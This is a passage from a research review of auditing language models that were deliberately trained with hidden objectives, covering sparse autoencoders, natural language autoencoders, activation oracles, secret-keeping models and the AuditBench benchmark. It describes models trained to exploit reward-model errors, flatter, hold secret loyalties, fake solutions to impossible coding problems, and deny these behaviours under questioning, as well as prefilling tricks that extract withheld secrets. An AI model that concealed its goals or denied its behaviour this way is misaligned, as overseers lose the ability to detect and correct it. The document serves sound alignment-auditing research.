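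The open replication suggests another possibility, that an SAE can have a useful feature but nobody can tell what it means. The Llama feature that tracked exploited errors but looked like a chemistry feature came from a ready-made SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the feature was also active on those documents, including their mentions of the Oxford study, so an auditor who had the documents could have used them to work out what it meant. Llama and Haiku are different models with different SAEs, so this may not be why the agents failed.

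A later study of the replication, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared answers in which the model hid its objective with answers in which it confessed. Some of the differences came from training, and others were existing language habits that had become stronger. The comparison requires confessions, which an auditor who doesn't yet know the secret will not have. The study does not offer the comparison as an auditing method.

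### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted a tool that would not depend on finding the planted documents. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the SAE's list of feature strengths with a few paragraphs of English. It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the target. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z into an estimate ĥ of the original activation. The researchers scale every activation to length one and train the pair to minimise

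loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where z = verbalizer(h) and ĥ = reconstructor(z)

The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. A language model normally looks up a stored vector for each token and passes it to the first layer. At one placeholder token in this prompt, the researchers replace the stored vector with the activation h, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes its description one token at a time. The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from. It receives the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into ĥ.

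An untrained copy produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage. The researchers cut ordinary texts off at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point. Opus saw only the text, not the activation, so its lists are educated guesses. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce Opus's list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list. After this stage, the explained variance is about 0.3 to 0.4.

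The verbalizer is then trained by reinforcement learning, because the reconstruction error can't be backpropagated through a choice of words as it can through an SAE. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes a group of descriptions of the same activation h, and each receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the activation reconstructed from that description. Training makes the descriptions with higher rewards in each group more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting away from normal language. Explained variance grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the NLAs in the study reached 0.6 to 0.8.

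Chalnev independently developed a closely related method. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* compares the principle to translation, where a text translated into another language and back should end up close to the original.

The loss does not require the description z to be true or readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled while explained variance kept rising. To look for a subtler code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

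NLAs are appealing for studying rare mechanisms because they describe concepts in English, which can express something that has never come up before, instead of needing a dictionary entry for each concept as an SAE does. But NLA training still minimises average error over ordinary text, so describing a rare mechanism incorrectly barely increases that error.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. Raising explained variance from 0.38 to 0.71 on Gemma-3-27B, an open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The trained verbalizer writes around 500 tokens for every activation. Reading a 10,000-token transcript in full would mean generating about five million tokens, so an auditor has to choose which transcript tokens to read.

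### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the original Haiku target. They trained an NLA and an SAE at the same layer, just before the middle of the model, on generic text without planted documents. The NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the target, as they would in an audit of a commercial model.

Before running any agents, the researchers applied the NLA to the marker that opens the assistant's turn in nine prompts, ranging from "What is your hidden goal?" to a request for an omelette recipe. Terms connected with reward-model errors became more frequent during the NLA's training, and some descriptions named the Oxford study. The increase was uneven, with a spike about halfway through that the researchers could not explain. They suggest that an NLA's recall of any single concept may not improve steadily, even though its reconstruction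 does. If so, an auditor cannot assume that the NLA with the best average score is the best at finding a particular secret.

The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator agent because it had no knowledge of the 2025 game. The agent could talk to the target, and the researchers varied which other tools it had across runs, using combinations of an SAE, an NLA and a search tool for the training data. At the end of each run, the agent wrote a report on the root cause and every related behaviour it had found.

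Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the target had learned of reward-model errors as a known, documented phenomenon; listing odd habits was not enough. The 2025 grader had given too little credit to reports that established this from the model's internals without finding the documents, so the researchers added a clause to correct this. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the instructions until the grader agreed with them, then kept the grader unchanged for all the runs. The clause probably helped NLAs most, although reports based on SAE features could also benefit.

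Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time. Agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. These rates are not comparable to the 13% rate of the 2025 agents, which were built on a different model with different software and could search the training data.

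In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and applied the NLA across the whole response. Some of the NLA's descriptions, most often those at the assistant marker, described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases" or something similar. With the SAE, agents found features for individual habits they could already see by chatting with the model, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model errors in general.

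NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits agents found, either. They instead helped agents connect a visible habit to its hidden cause, which is what agents are scored on in this game. A win rate of 12% to 15% also means about six or seven failed reports for each successful one. The grader in the experiment knew the answer, but a real auditor would have to work out which report to believe.

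The choice of layer made a large difference. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits but never the reward model. This fits the 2025 researchers' finding that the reward-model features were around the middle of the network and not in later layers. Those researchers had the planted documents to guide them, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose, and each additional layer needs its own NLA.

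The verbalizer was itself a copy of the model with the secret, which complicates the result. Its weights already held the Oxford study, so it could have mentioned reward-model errors without finding anything about them in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the result as NLA training drawing out knowledge latent in the target. The failure at the later layer suggests that the activation did matter, because the target's weights contained the same knowledge in that case too. Whether the knowledge came from the activation or the weights may not matter to someone who only wants a lead, but it matters more for the claim that the NLA read the target's reasoning as the target added the chocolate.

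When agents could search the training data, those limited to the pretraining text did better than those with all of the data. Agents with all of it usually assumed that the problem lay in the later training stages and searched there, while agents with only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the planted documents almost immediately. The NLA did not help agents that had only the pretraining text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe it as almost a distraction in that setting. It did raise the win rate of agents with the full data. The SAE helped in neither case.

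A developer with a searchable archive should therefore search it first, if some document states the secret. Anthropic notes that in practice such data may be extremely rare, or that no specific data may be responsible for the behavior. Results from the Haiku target don't show how well NLAs would work in the second case, because the target was trained on documents that stated its secret in full.

### False statements and good reconstructions

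NLA descriptions contain many false statements. For a couplet about a carrot, one description quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", which appears nowhere in the prompt. To see which statements can be trusted, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model check each claim against the text. Claims about the general theme were true about 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims that named a person, place or work and 24% for claims about exact details. Most of the errors were near misses. For a text on Korean historical records, for example, the NLA mentioned a chronicle that was real and from the same dynasty but did not appear in the text.

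The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved during training, even though the reward should favour true claims. When the researchers deleted single claims from the descriptions, losing a true claim harmed reconstruction more than losing a false one. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that in three open models trained with the same recipe, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved, although the descriptions also became more useful for prediction. A modified version, Flow-NLA, kept much of that benefit with a smaller increase in false claims.

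Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the problem is the reconstruction criterion. A good reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, but not that the text describes it correctly. Similarly, someone who asks for "the Swedish guy in accounts" may be directed to the right colleague even if he is Norwegian. The reconstructor only has to learn which activations go with which descriptions, so a consistent error in the descriptions works as well as a correct statement.

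A later experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, showed that an NLA can reach nearly normal explained variance while making mostly implausible statements. The experimenters trained one NLA in the usual way. For the supervised stage of a second NLA's training, they had Claude write statements that were related to each text but false. For an advertisement about Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. After the supervised stage, the second NLA had an explained variance of 0.33, against 0.61 for the first. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.68 and 0.70, but a judge still rated 99.3% of the second NLA's statements implausible.

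The ordinary NLA in that experiment also did poorly. The share of its statements that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning, far below the rates for the Opus NLA, even though the Opus NLA had lower explained variance (0.61). The small model and small set of training texts probably explain part of the poor result. Even so, explained variance can't be used to compare the truthfulness of NLAs across models.

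Part of the explanation is that reconstruction depends mostly on a few words. Even in its false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last token of the text correctly, and an NLA trained only on each description's closing paragraph, which covers that token, reached 0.67. Names and numbers also matter a lot, even when they are wrong. In a test on the larger Qwen 3.6-27B, replacing them with others of the same kind lowered explained variance by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topic and style lowered it by only 0.07. About 90% of these names and numbers had no support in the input. A wrong name may still indicate the right sort of name, which would help the reconstructor while misleading a reader.

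However, making an NLA more truthful does not seem to worsen its reconstructions. When the experimenter added a reward for names and numbers that occur in the source text, the share of names and numbers found there rose from 12% to 42%, and explained variance did not fall. The reward depends only on exact matches, so it can make an NLA more accurate about the input without making it more accurate about what the model is doing with that input.

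*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) takes a stricter approach, judging separately whether each claim is true of the activation. It also scores descriptions with an independent reconstructor alongside the one trained with the verbalizer. This is a sensible precaution because two models trained together can develop conventions that nobody else would understand.

For everyday use, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading NLA output for its themes and giving little weight to any single claim. They trust a specific claim more when it recurs across several tokens. In their test on the last ten tokens of each text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. They also recommend confirming findings with an independent method, as they did in their audits of Anthropic's own models.

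All of this evidence concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Auditors mostly want to know about the model's reasoning, and there is nothing to check those claims against. A claim that recurs across tokens is also less well supported than it seems, because the same verbalizer generates every description and can repeat a mistake at every token.

The advice to look for repeated themes suits the Haiku target particularly well, because its reward-model features were active on more than 90% of assistant markers and the theme had many chances to recur. A mechanism active on a single token of a long conversation would appear in at most one description, and a reader following this advice would dismiss it as noise.

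## Models trained to keep a secret

White-box tools are most likely to reveal a model's hidden knowledge if the model is using that knowledge while an auditor reads its activations. This is often the case for the three kinds of model that Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Each relies on a secret to do its ordinary task but withholds the secret when asked about it.

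### Three secrets

The first model plays Taboo, a party game in which one player describes a word without saying it. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a small open chat model from Google, on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives clues to a single word, such as "gold", and the user guesses. The word never appears in the training data, so the model had to infer it from clues about wedding rings and Olympic victories. They used another 150 examples to train it to refuse demands for the word.

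The second model, also made from Gemma, answers as though it knows the user's gender. In one training example, a user asks how much iron they need each day, and the answer is 18 mg for the "female" version and 8 mg for the "male" version. Both versions learned to deny knowing the user's gender. The third model, made from Llama 3.3 70B, receives an ordinary question along with an instruction in Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. It answers the question as instructed, for instance by explaining quantum computing as a chat between Alice and Bob, but it won't reveal the instruction to the user.

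Narrow training can make a secret artificially easy to read. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the first two models without any unrelated conversations. This biased the activations towards the secret, and white-box tools performed unrealistically well on the Taboo model. The researchers therefore trained the final versions on ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related material.

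Even so, these models are a favourable case. A model has to represent "gold" in some form while it writes clues to it, so the mechanism isn't rare at that moment. The auditor, a small language model, also knew what kind of secret to look for. The researchers chose which tokens to read based on the secret. They looked for the word at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the user's gender at first-person pronouns in the user's question, and the instruction at the encoded string. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have to work out both what kind of secret to look for and which tokens to read.

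### Prompting compared with reading activations

In each trial, the auditor saw one prompt, the model's answer and the output of one tool. Ordinary prompts were requests for the model's usual task, such as giving a clue. Direct prompts were demands for the secret, some written as if from a developer who needed it for a bug report. The auditor had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the instruction. For the instruction, GPT-4 scored the closest guess from 0 to 100.

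The white-box tools included the logit lens and a simpler relative, which lists the tokens whose stored input vectors are most similar to the activation. The SAEs were ready-made ones for the original models. To choose which features to show the auditor, the researchers ranked them by

score = (average strength on the chosen tokens) × log(1 ÷ share of all tokens on which the feature is active)

The second factor favours rare features. A feature active on one token in 100,000 gets five times the weight of a feature active on one token in ten. The auditor then received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to those features' directions.

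The black-box methods included two kinds of prefilling. The researchers started either the assistant's answer ("My secret is:") or the user's next message, and let the model finish it. They tested both kinds only on direct prompts. Each cell below gives the result on ordinary prompts, then on direct prompts. The results are percentages of correct guesses, except for the instruction, where they are similarity scores.

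| Given to the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and answer only | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
| Logit lens | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85 / 3 | 49 / 52 | 56 / 58 |
| SAE descriptions | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| SAE tokens | 85 / 3 | 35 / 42 | 58 / 61 |
| Prefilled assistant's answer | – / 4 | – / 96 | – / 95 |
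| Prefilled user's message | – / 7 | – / 97 | – / 98 |

Prefilling clearly beat every white-box tool on the instruction and beat the best one by about ten points on gender. On the secret word, every method failed when the auditor relied on direct prompts. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the model can refuse to say "gold" without representing the word internally, so most refusals leave nothing for the tools to detect. When the model was giving clues, the logit lens doubled the auditor's success rate. An auditor with white-box access should therefore get the model to use its secret instead of asking for it.

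The logit lens's 84% can't be fairly compared with prefilling's far lower scores on the word, because the auditor also had a clue that was enough for 42% by itself. A capable investigator could also simply have played the game for several turns. Prefilling failed on the word partly because the fine-tuning had suppressed that English token. Asking for the word in another language worked notably better.

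The hidden-instruction results have a different limitation. The researchers chose an auditor that can't decode Base64, because one that could would have read the instruction directly from the prompt.

No white-box tool was best on all three secrets, and an unhelpful tool could make the auditor less successful. When the researchers showed the auditor logit lens output from the original Gemma, which has no secret word, the auditor's success with clues fell from 42% to 19%. Prefilling also needed tuning, because success on a validation set ranged from 45% to 88% (guessing would give 50%) across ten openings for the gender model.

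### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle answers an auditor's questions instead of producing these lists of tokens and features. The auditor can give it activations from the Taboo model and ask, "What is the secret word in this text?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles from copies of the models they wanted to read.

To question an oracle, the auditor first runs the target model on a prompt and records its activations v₁, …, v_K at a middle layer. The oracle's own prompt contains the layer number, K placeholder tokens and the question. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds one recorded activation at each placeholder:

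h′ᵢ = hᵢ + ‖hᵢ‖ · vᵢ ÷ ‖vᵢ‖

Here hᵢ is the oracle's activation at placeholder i before the addition. The formula rescales each vᵢ to the same length as hᵢ, so activations from different layers are added at a comparable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained each open-model oracle on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicted the text just before or after the tokens the activations came from. Another 336,000 were yes/no questions, such as whether a film review was positive. The remaining 64,000 asked about a model that had been told to behave a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for Llama 3.3 70B.

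The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, never on activations from a model that kept a secret. An oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being prompted and learns by reconstructing it.

### The oracles' results on the same secrets

Karvonen and colleagues used the direct prompts, on which the models refuse, and compared their oracles with the earlier results:

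| Secret | Best earlier white-box tool | Activation oracle | Best black-box method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word | 4% | 21% | 7% |
| Hidden instruction | 52% | 59% | 97% |
| User's gender | 87% | 97% | 98% |

The result for the secret word suggests that some refusals leave a trace that usually didn't yield a correct guess with the logit lens or SAEs. However, the oracle was tested on 20 words, while the earlier figures cover three. The researchers also wrote two questions per secret and kept the one that worked better on separate validation prompts. For the secret word, reading only the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn gave noticeably better results than reading the whole prompt. For the other secrets, reading a single chosen token gave worse results. The researchers point out that an auditor who doesn't know the answer would struggle to make that choice.

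Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the same work, warns that an oracle may be too expressive. Suppose a model's activations contain several clues that a user is Irish, but not that conclusion. An oracle could draw the conclusion itself and report it as the model's belief. The hidden instruction may be an example, because the oracle is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which has some ability to decode Base64. It might recover the encoded string from the activations and decode it itself.

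The oracles did much worse on facts that the model had no immediate need to use. Karvonen and colleagues taught models the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 invented people. They then gave each model only a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and asked the oracle about her. The oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The models themselves answered over 80% of such questions correctly when asked in the format they had trained on. The gap may exist because a name alone does not make a model recall someone's favourite food. The models' knowledge was also brittle, since they did little better than chance on yes/no versions of the questions.

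### Doubts about the answers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering oracles for Claude Opus 4.6, some of them starting from natural language autoencoders. Scores moved by about 10% in either direction when the researchers reworded a question, for example from asking why the assistant had given an answer to asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The oracles also confidently invented explanations. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one explained the assistant's behaviour with an irrelevant theory about making a brand name memorable. An oracle can build a plausible story around the question, so its inventions are harder to spot than an autoencoder's. Training on a single narrow set of questions probably made both problems worse.

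In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released for the open Qwen3 models. A judge model rated 49% of the answers about reasoning problems as vague or generic. When asked to predict the answers to sums, the oracle repeatedly answered 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was −8369.

The researchers' main concern is text inversion, where an oracle recovers the words near an activation and answers from those words alone. To test for it, they found neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that a model had written both for complete maths problems and for problems with a missing number. The oracle gave the same verdict for both problems in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified what was missing. But when the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle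 detected the change before a reader of the output could.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) responded in *Building Better Activation Oracles* by changing how the oracles are trained. They had a language model split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They also supplied activations from five neighbouring layers and injected them more strongly. With these and other changes, the score on their new benchmark rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, but found the new oracles less vague and easier to use.

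*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes that an oracle answers in a plain sentence that gives no sign of how certain the answer is. To address this, Bauer and colleagues ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight responses agree. On the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. In a thousand cases, an auditor would get about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, instead of 466 right and 534 wrong. The filter is worthwhile for someone who needs a reliable lead, but it would also let through a mistake that the oracle makes every time, such as answering 10 to every sum.

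Training an oracle on the suspect model itself can make it worse at finding the secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) tested this with Taboo models made from Qwen3-8B. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different word and only 35% for oracles trained on the same model they were tested on. A simple classifier could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to say it, so the information had reached them. They may have learned to ignore something that was present in every training example. The 94% probably overstates how well such an oracle would usually do, because these Taboo models had trained on nothing but the game. But the drop matters to an auditor who has no earlier version of the model to train an oracle on.

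### Facts that censored models avoid

Some models withhold knowledge even though no researcher planted a secret in them. Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, or answer them falsely, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have learned some of the facts. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) collected 90 such questions and more than 1,500 facts that a truthful answer might mention.

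Several methods drew out more of these facts. One put 16 truthful answers on other subjects in the prompt. Another dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to speak. Both are black-box methods, and they also worked on larger censored models, including DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on examples of general honesty, which requires access to the weights, worked best on the smaller of the two main Qwen models. It raised the share of facts revealed over ten answers per question from 26% to 73%. The training examples were unrelated to the censored topics, so they can't have taught the model those facts.

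One method is to write the start of the user's next message and have the model continue it. This worked best on all three planted secrets, but in this test it made answers less honest than doing nothing. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words, while the larger one usually finished the user's message and then wrote a censored reply. This is one reason to be careful about choosing audit methods by their results on planted secrets.

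White-box tools did not have a clear advantage here either. Casademunt and colleagues tried an SAE trained on random text and kept Chinese topics out of its feature descriptions so that it could not simply retrieve the answers. A few features seemed to add information, but most just reflected the words that activated them. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to detect false answers, using activations from unrelated honest and dishonest prompts. It did about as well as asking the smaller model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it, and worse than asking the larger one.

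Jakkli and colleagues tested activation oracles on three of these topics. An ordinary copy of Qwen given only the conversation did about as well as the oracle, and on two topics it gave more detail about what was being censored. The oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations. It was made from Qwen and already contained the facts, and its training seems to have weakened the censorship. An auditor who uses an oracle should therefore also run it without activations, because any information it gives in both cases did not come from the target's activations.

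## AuditBench: 56 models with hidden behaviours

In the secret-keeping experiments, the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The audits of the Haiku model were harder, but they all had the same target, so a tool's success might have depended on how the researchers built that model. AuditBench has 56 targets, and its investigator agent isn't told whether it is looking for a political bias, a habit of flattery or a dishonest way of writing code.

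### The design

Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or promoting the model itself, appear in most conversations. Others, such as a secret loyalty to one country or opposition to AI regulation, appear only in particular situations. They planted each behaviour in two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic documents for one and transcript distillation for the other. They then trained two versions of each of these 28 models not to confess, using a different method for each version, which made 56 models.

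The training data for this last step came from an automated interrogator questioning a Claude model instructed to act out the behaviour and deny having it. Whenever the Claude model confessed, another model rewrote the answer to remove the admission. The simpler of the two methods, supervised fine-tuning, trains the target to give the rewritten answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid. In a summary from March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this training, models that had learned their behaviour from documents confessed in about 51% of test answers, and models that had learned it from transcripts confessed in about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

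The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It can write up to 25,000 tokens during an investigation and must then reduce its findings to ten guesses. Another model compares these with the true behaviour, and the run succeeds if any of the ten describes it specifically. Wrong guesses carry no penalty. The investigator also starts with the information that there is something to find, since every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour.

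The agent can always chat with the target and set its instructions. The researchers tested this alone and with each of 12 tools, which makes 13 configurations:

| Kind of tool | Tools |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Prefilling; having the target write the user's messages; plain text completion without the chat format; transcripts from Petri |
| Black-box with a helper model | Prefilling; writing the user's messages; text completion |
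| White-box | Honesty steering; steering derived from prefills; SAE; logit lens; activation oracle |

Petri is an automated auditing program that expands short instructions into long conversations with a target. The researchers ran it beforehand and gave the agent the 50 conversations that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour. The helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time, following the agent's hint if there is one, and returns all of the target's responses. The researchers call these "scaffolded" tools. The full design has 16 runs for each model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

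The current version of the study corrects a fault in the first one. While checking the agent's transcripts, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some KTO models continued past the end of an answer and invented the user's reply. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. In the worst model, 66.3% of responses to a set of test prompts included an invented reply, compared with 0.6% after the researchers corrected the data and retrained the model. They then reran all the experiments. The fault could have made some audits easier, because a model that writes the user's messages sometimes reveals what it was trained on.

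### Results

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With the best scaffolded black-box tool, it succeeded in 58.0%.

The chat-only figure looks high for models that almost never confess. One reason is that a model that refuses to admit to flattery can still flatter, and the agent could identify such behaviours from ordinary answers. In the comments on the announcement by Sheshadri and colleagues, a reader who had asked the authors about this passed on three more reasons: the training against confession works well on many behaviours but not at all on some, allowing ten guesses makes the test easy, and it is hard to make a model hide something from questions unlike those it was trained on.

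White-box tools helped most on the easiest group of models, where they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. These models had learned their hidden behaviours from documents and were trained with supervised fine-tuning not to confess them. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit because they helped on some behaviours and hurt on others. Honesty steering lowered success to 22.3%. The agent sees a normal and a steered answer side by side, and it tends to spend its time on the steered model's false confessions.

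No tool added more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, the models planted with transcripts and trained with KTO. Each configuration had 224 runs on this group (14 models with 16 runs each), so 2.1 points is about five runs, which could easily be chance. The results on this group therefore give no reason to prefer any tool, black-box or white-box, over the others.

The scaffolded tools also have an advantage in the overall comparison that has little to do with whether they read the target's outputs or its internals. A single call can return the target's responses to 100 prompts, and the helper's writing doesn't count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens. No white-box tool had a helper. The agent couldn't choose the text for the SAE, the logit lens or the activation oracle, which always reported on the same 50 questions, such as "What question are you hoping I never ask?" Without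 a helper, prefilling was no better than chat alone, and having the target write the user's messages gave only modest gains. Much of the black-box tools' lead in AuditBench may therefore come from the number and variety of prompts.

### Three searches

The model that opposes AI regulation shows this behaviour only when the conversation turns to specific laws. The agent exposed it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the SAE, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with scaffolded prefilling. The SAE's output included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed that the model was sceptical only of rules on AI.

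The SAE tool reports on the same 50 questions every time, so the agent presumably had much the same evidence in all 16 runs. The mechanism was in the output and was not too hard to find, but the agent reached the right conclusion in only 8 runs.

This is the best result for white-box tools in AuditBench, but it may overstate how well they work. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 models for developing their tools, including this one. They chose the SAE's filter settings partly by how well its output indicated the hidden behaviour in these models. Some of the 50 questions also concern monitoring and AI safety research, so features for AI governance might be active even in an ordinary Llama. If so, the tool would suggest AI regulation for many targets, and the agent could include it among its ten guesses each time without penalty.

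This one model also has a large effect on the averages. Activation oracles added 13 successes on it, which raises the success rate across the 224 runs on the easiest group by 5.8 percentage points. White-box tools raised that rate by only 6.7 points.

Another model gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. The tools probably failed because the generic questions don't come from anyone at Anthropic, so nothing would have triggered the mechanism, and even the most careful reading of the activations might have found nothing.

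Using the scaffolded tool that has the target write the user's messages, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version planted with documents, and in all 16 on the version planted with transcripts. The target wrote messages such as "I am a researcher from Anthropic, studying AI systems". When the agent sent it similar messages, the target responded with praise. The agent then tried users from other AI companies and saw that the target responded differently. The tool succeeded because it supplied the trigger, which analysing prompts without the trigger could not have done. It worked on the version planted with transcripts even though that training had covered only the assistant's side of the conversations.

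In the third case, the model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The agents saw a feature for competitive programming formats but never gave the model an impossible problem. The feature is an obvious clue in hindsight, but someone who doesn't know the answer could as easily take it to mean that the model is unusually good at programming contests, or that it writes insecure code. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a given hypothesis, but hard to come up with the right one among so many.

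### From a tool's output to a conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for the difference between what a tool can reveal and what an agent achieves with it. They could measure this gap because they also tested the tools without an agent. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 reads a tool's output once and makes ten guesses. In the other, a stronger model that knows the true behaviour decides whether each piece of output would help an auditor find it. The tool passes on a given target if at least a tenth of its output is judged helpful.

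The second test is more lenient because the judge knows the answer. A judge who knows that a model cheats on impossible programming problems can see the value of a feature for contest formats, while an agent has to think of cheating first. The researchers told the judge to reject signals so subtle that a busy auditor would overlook them, but a known answer is difficult to disregard. These tests take far fewer resources than full investigations, so they were useful for developing the tools, but tools that did well on them often failed to help the agent.

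The researchers give three explanations. One is that agents underuse good tools. Agents typically had the target write a user's message only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary questions, even when instructed to use the tool often. With prefilling, they often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose of prefilling.

Tools can also distract agents. With Petri's transcripts, agents found behaviours that develop over several turns, which ordinary questioning tends to miss. But they relied on the transcripts so heavily that they overlooked behaviours they would otherwise have found by chatting with the model, and their overall success was about the same. Adding a tool therefore has a drawback even when its output is accurate, because it takes up some of the agent's limited attention.

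The third explanation is that a hypothesis is hard to form, as with the programming model. This explanation is the most relevant to interpretability, because SAEs and the logit lens return topics or words, and the agent must then work out what behaviour would account for them.

### Better filtering and better agents

Better filtering might help if the information is there and the agent fails to use it, but Sheshadri and colleagues had already put considerable work into filtering. A language model first removes SAE features that concern punctuation, grammar or other generic matters. It then scores how well the remaining features at each position fit a common theme, and the tool discards positions that score below 0.4. The researchers tried 11 thresholds before choosing this one. Lower thresholds let in too much noise, and higher ones removed too much useful output.

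Designing filters like these requires guessing in advance what will matter. The model is instructed to reject features about the assistant's communication style, which could include direct evidence of flattery or growing peppiness. A single revealing feature among unrelated ones would also fail the test for a common theme.

Ranking features by strength is also a problem for rare mechanisms. The feature that led Team 1 to the Haiku model's secret was almost 200 places down the list, so AuditBench's cut-off at the 50 strongest features would have removed it. In the secret-keeping experiments, Cywiński and colleagues gave more weight to features that are rarely active, which is probably a better choice for an audit. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against one carefully tuned way of presenting SAE features, but weaker evidence against SAEs in general. Still, every filter shortens the list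 at the risk of removing the relevant feature, and an auditor cannot tune a filter on a behaviour that is still hidden.

A more capable agent might make filtering less important. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research newsletter, concludes that the agent is the bottleneck in AuditBench, not the tools, and notes that Claude Haiku 4.5 is quite a weak auditor. Much stronger models are now available. Anthropic also had more success on the Haiku target when it pooled the findings of many agents, which is evidence that a better arrangement of agents helps.

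A stronger agent would probably think of trying an impossible programming problem. But it would also be better at chatting, so its success rate without tools would rise, and the gain from a white-box tool could shrink even as the agent used it better. No agent can draw the right conclusion from output that contains no trace of the mechanism, which is probably what happened with the model that praises Anthropic researchers.

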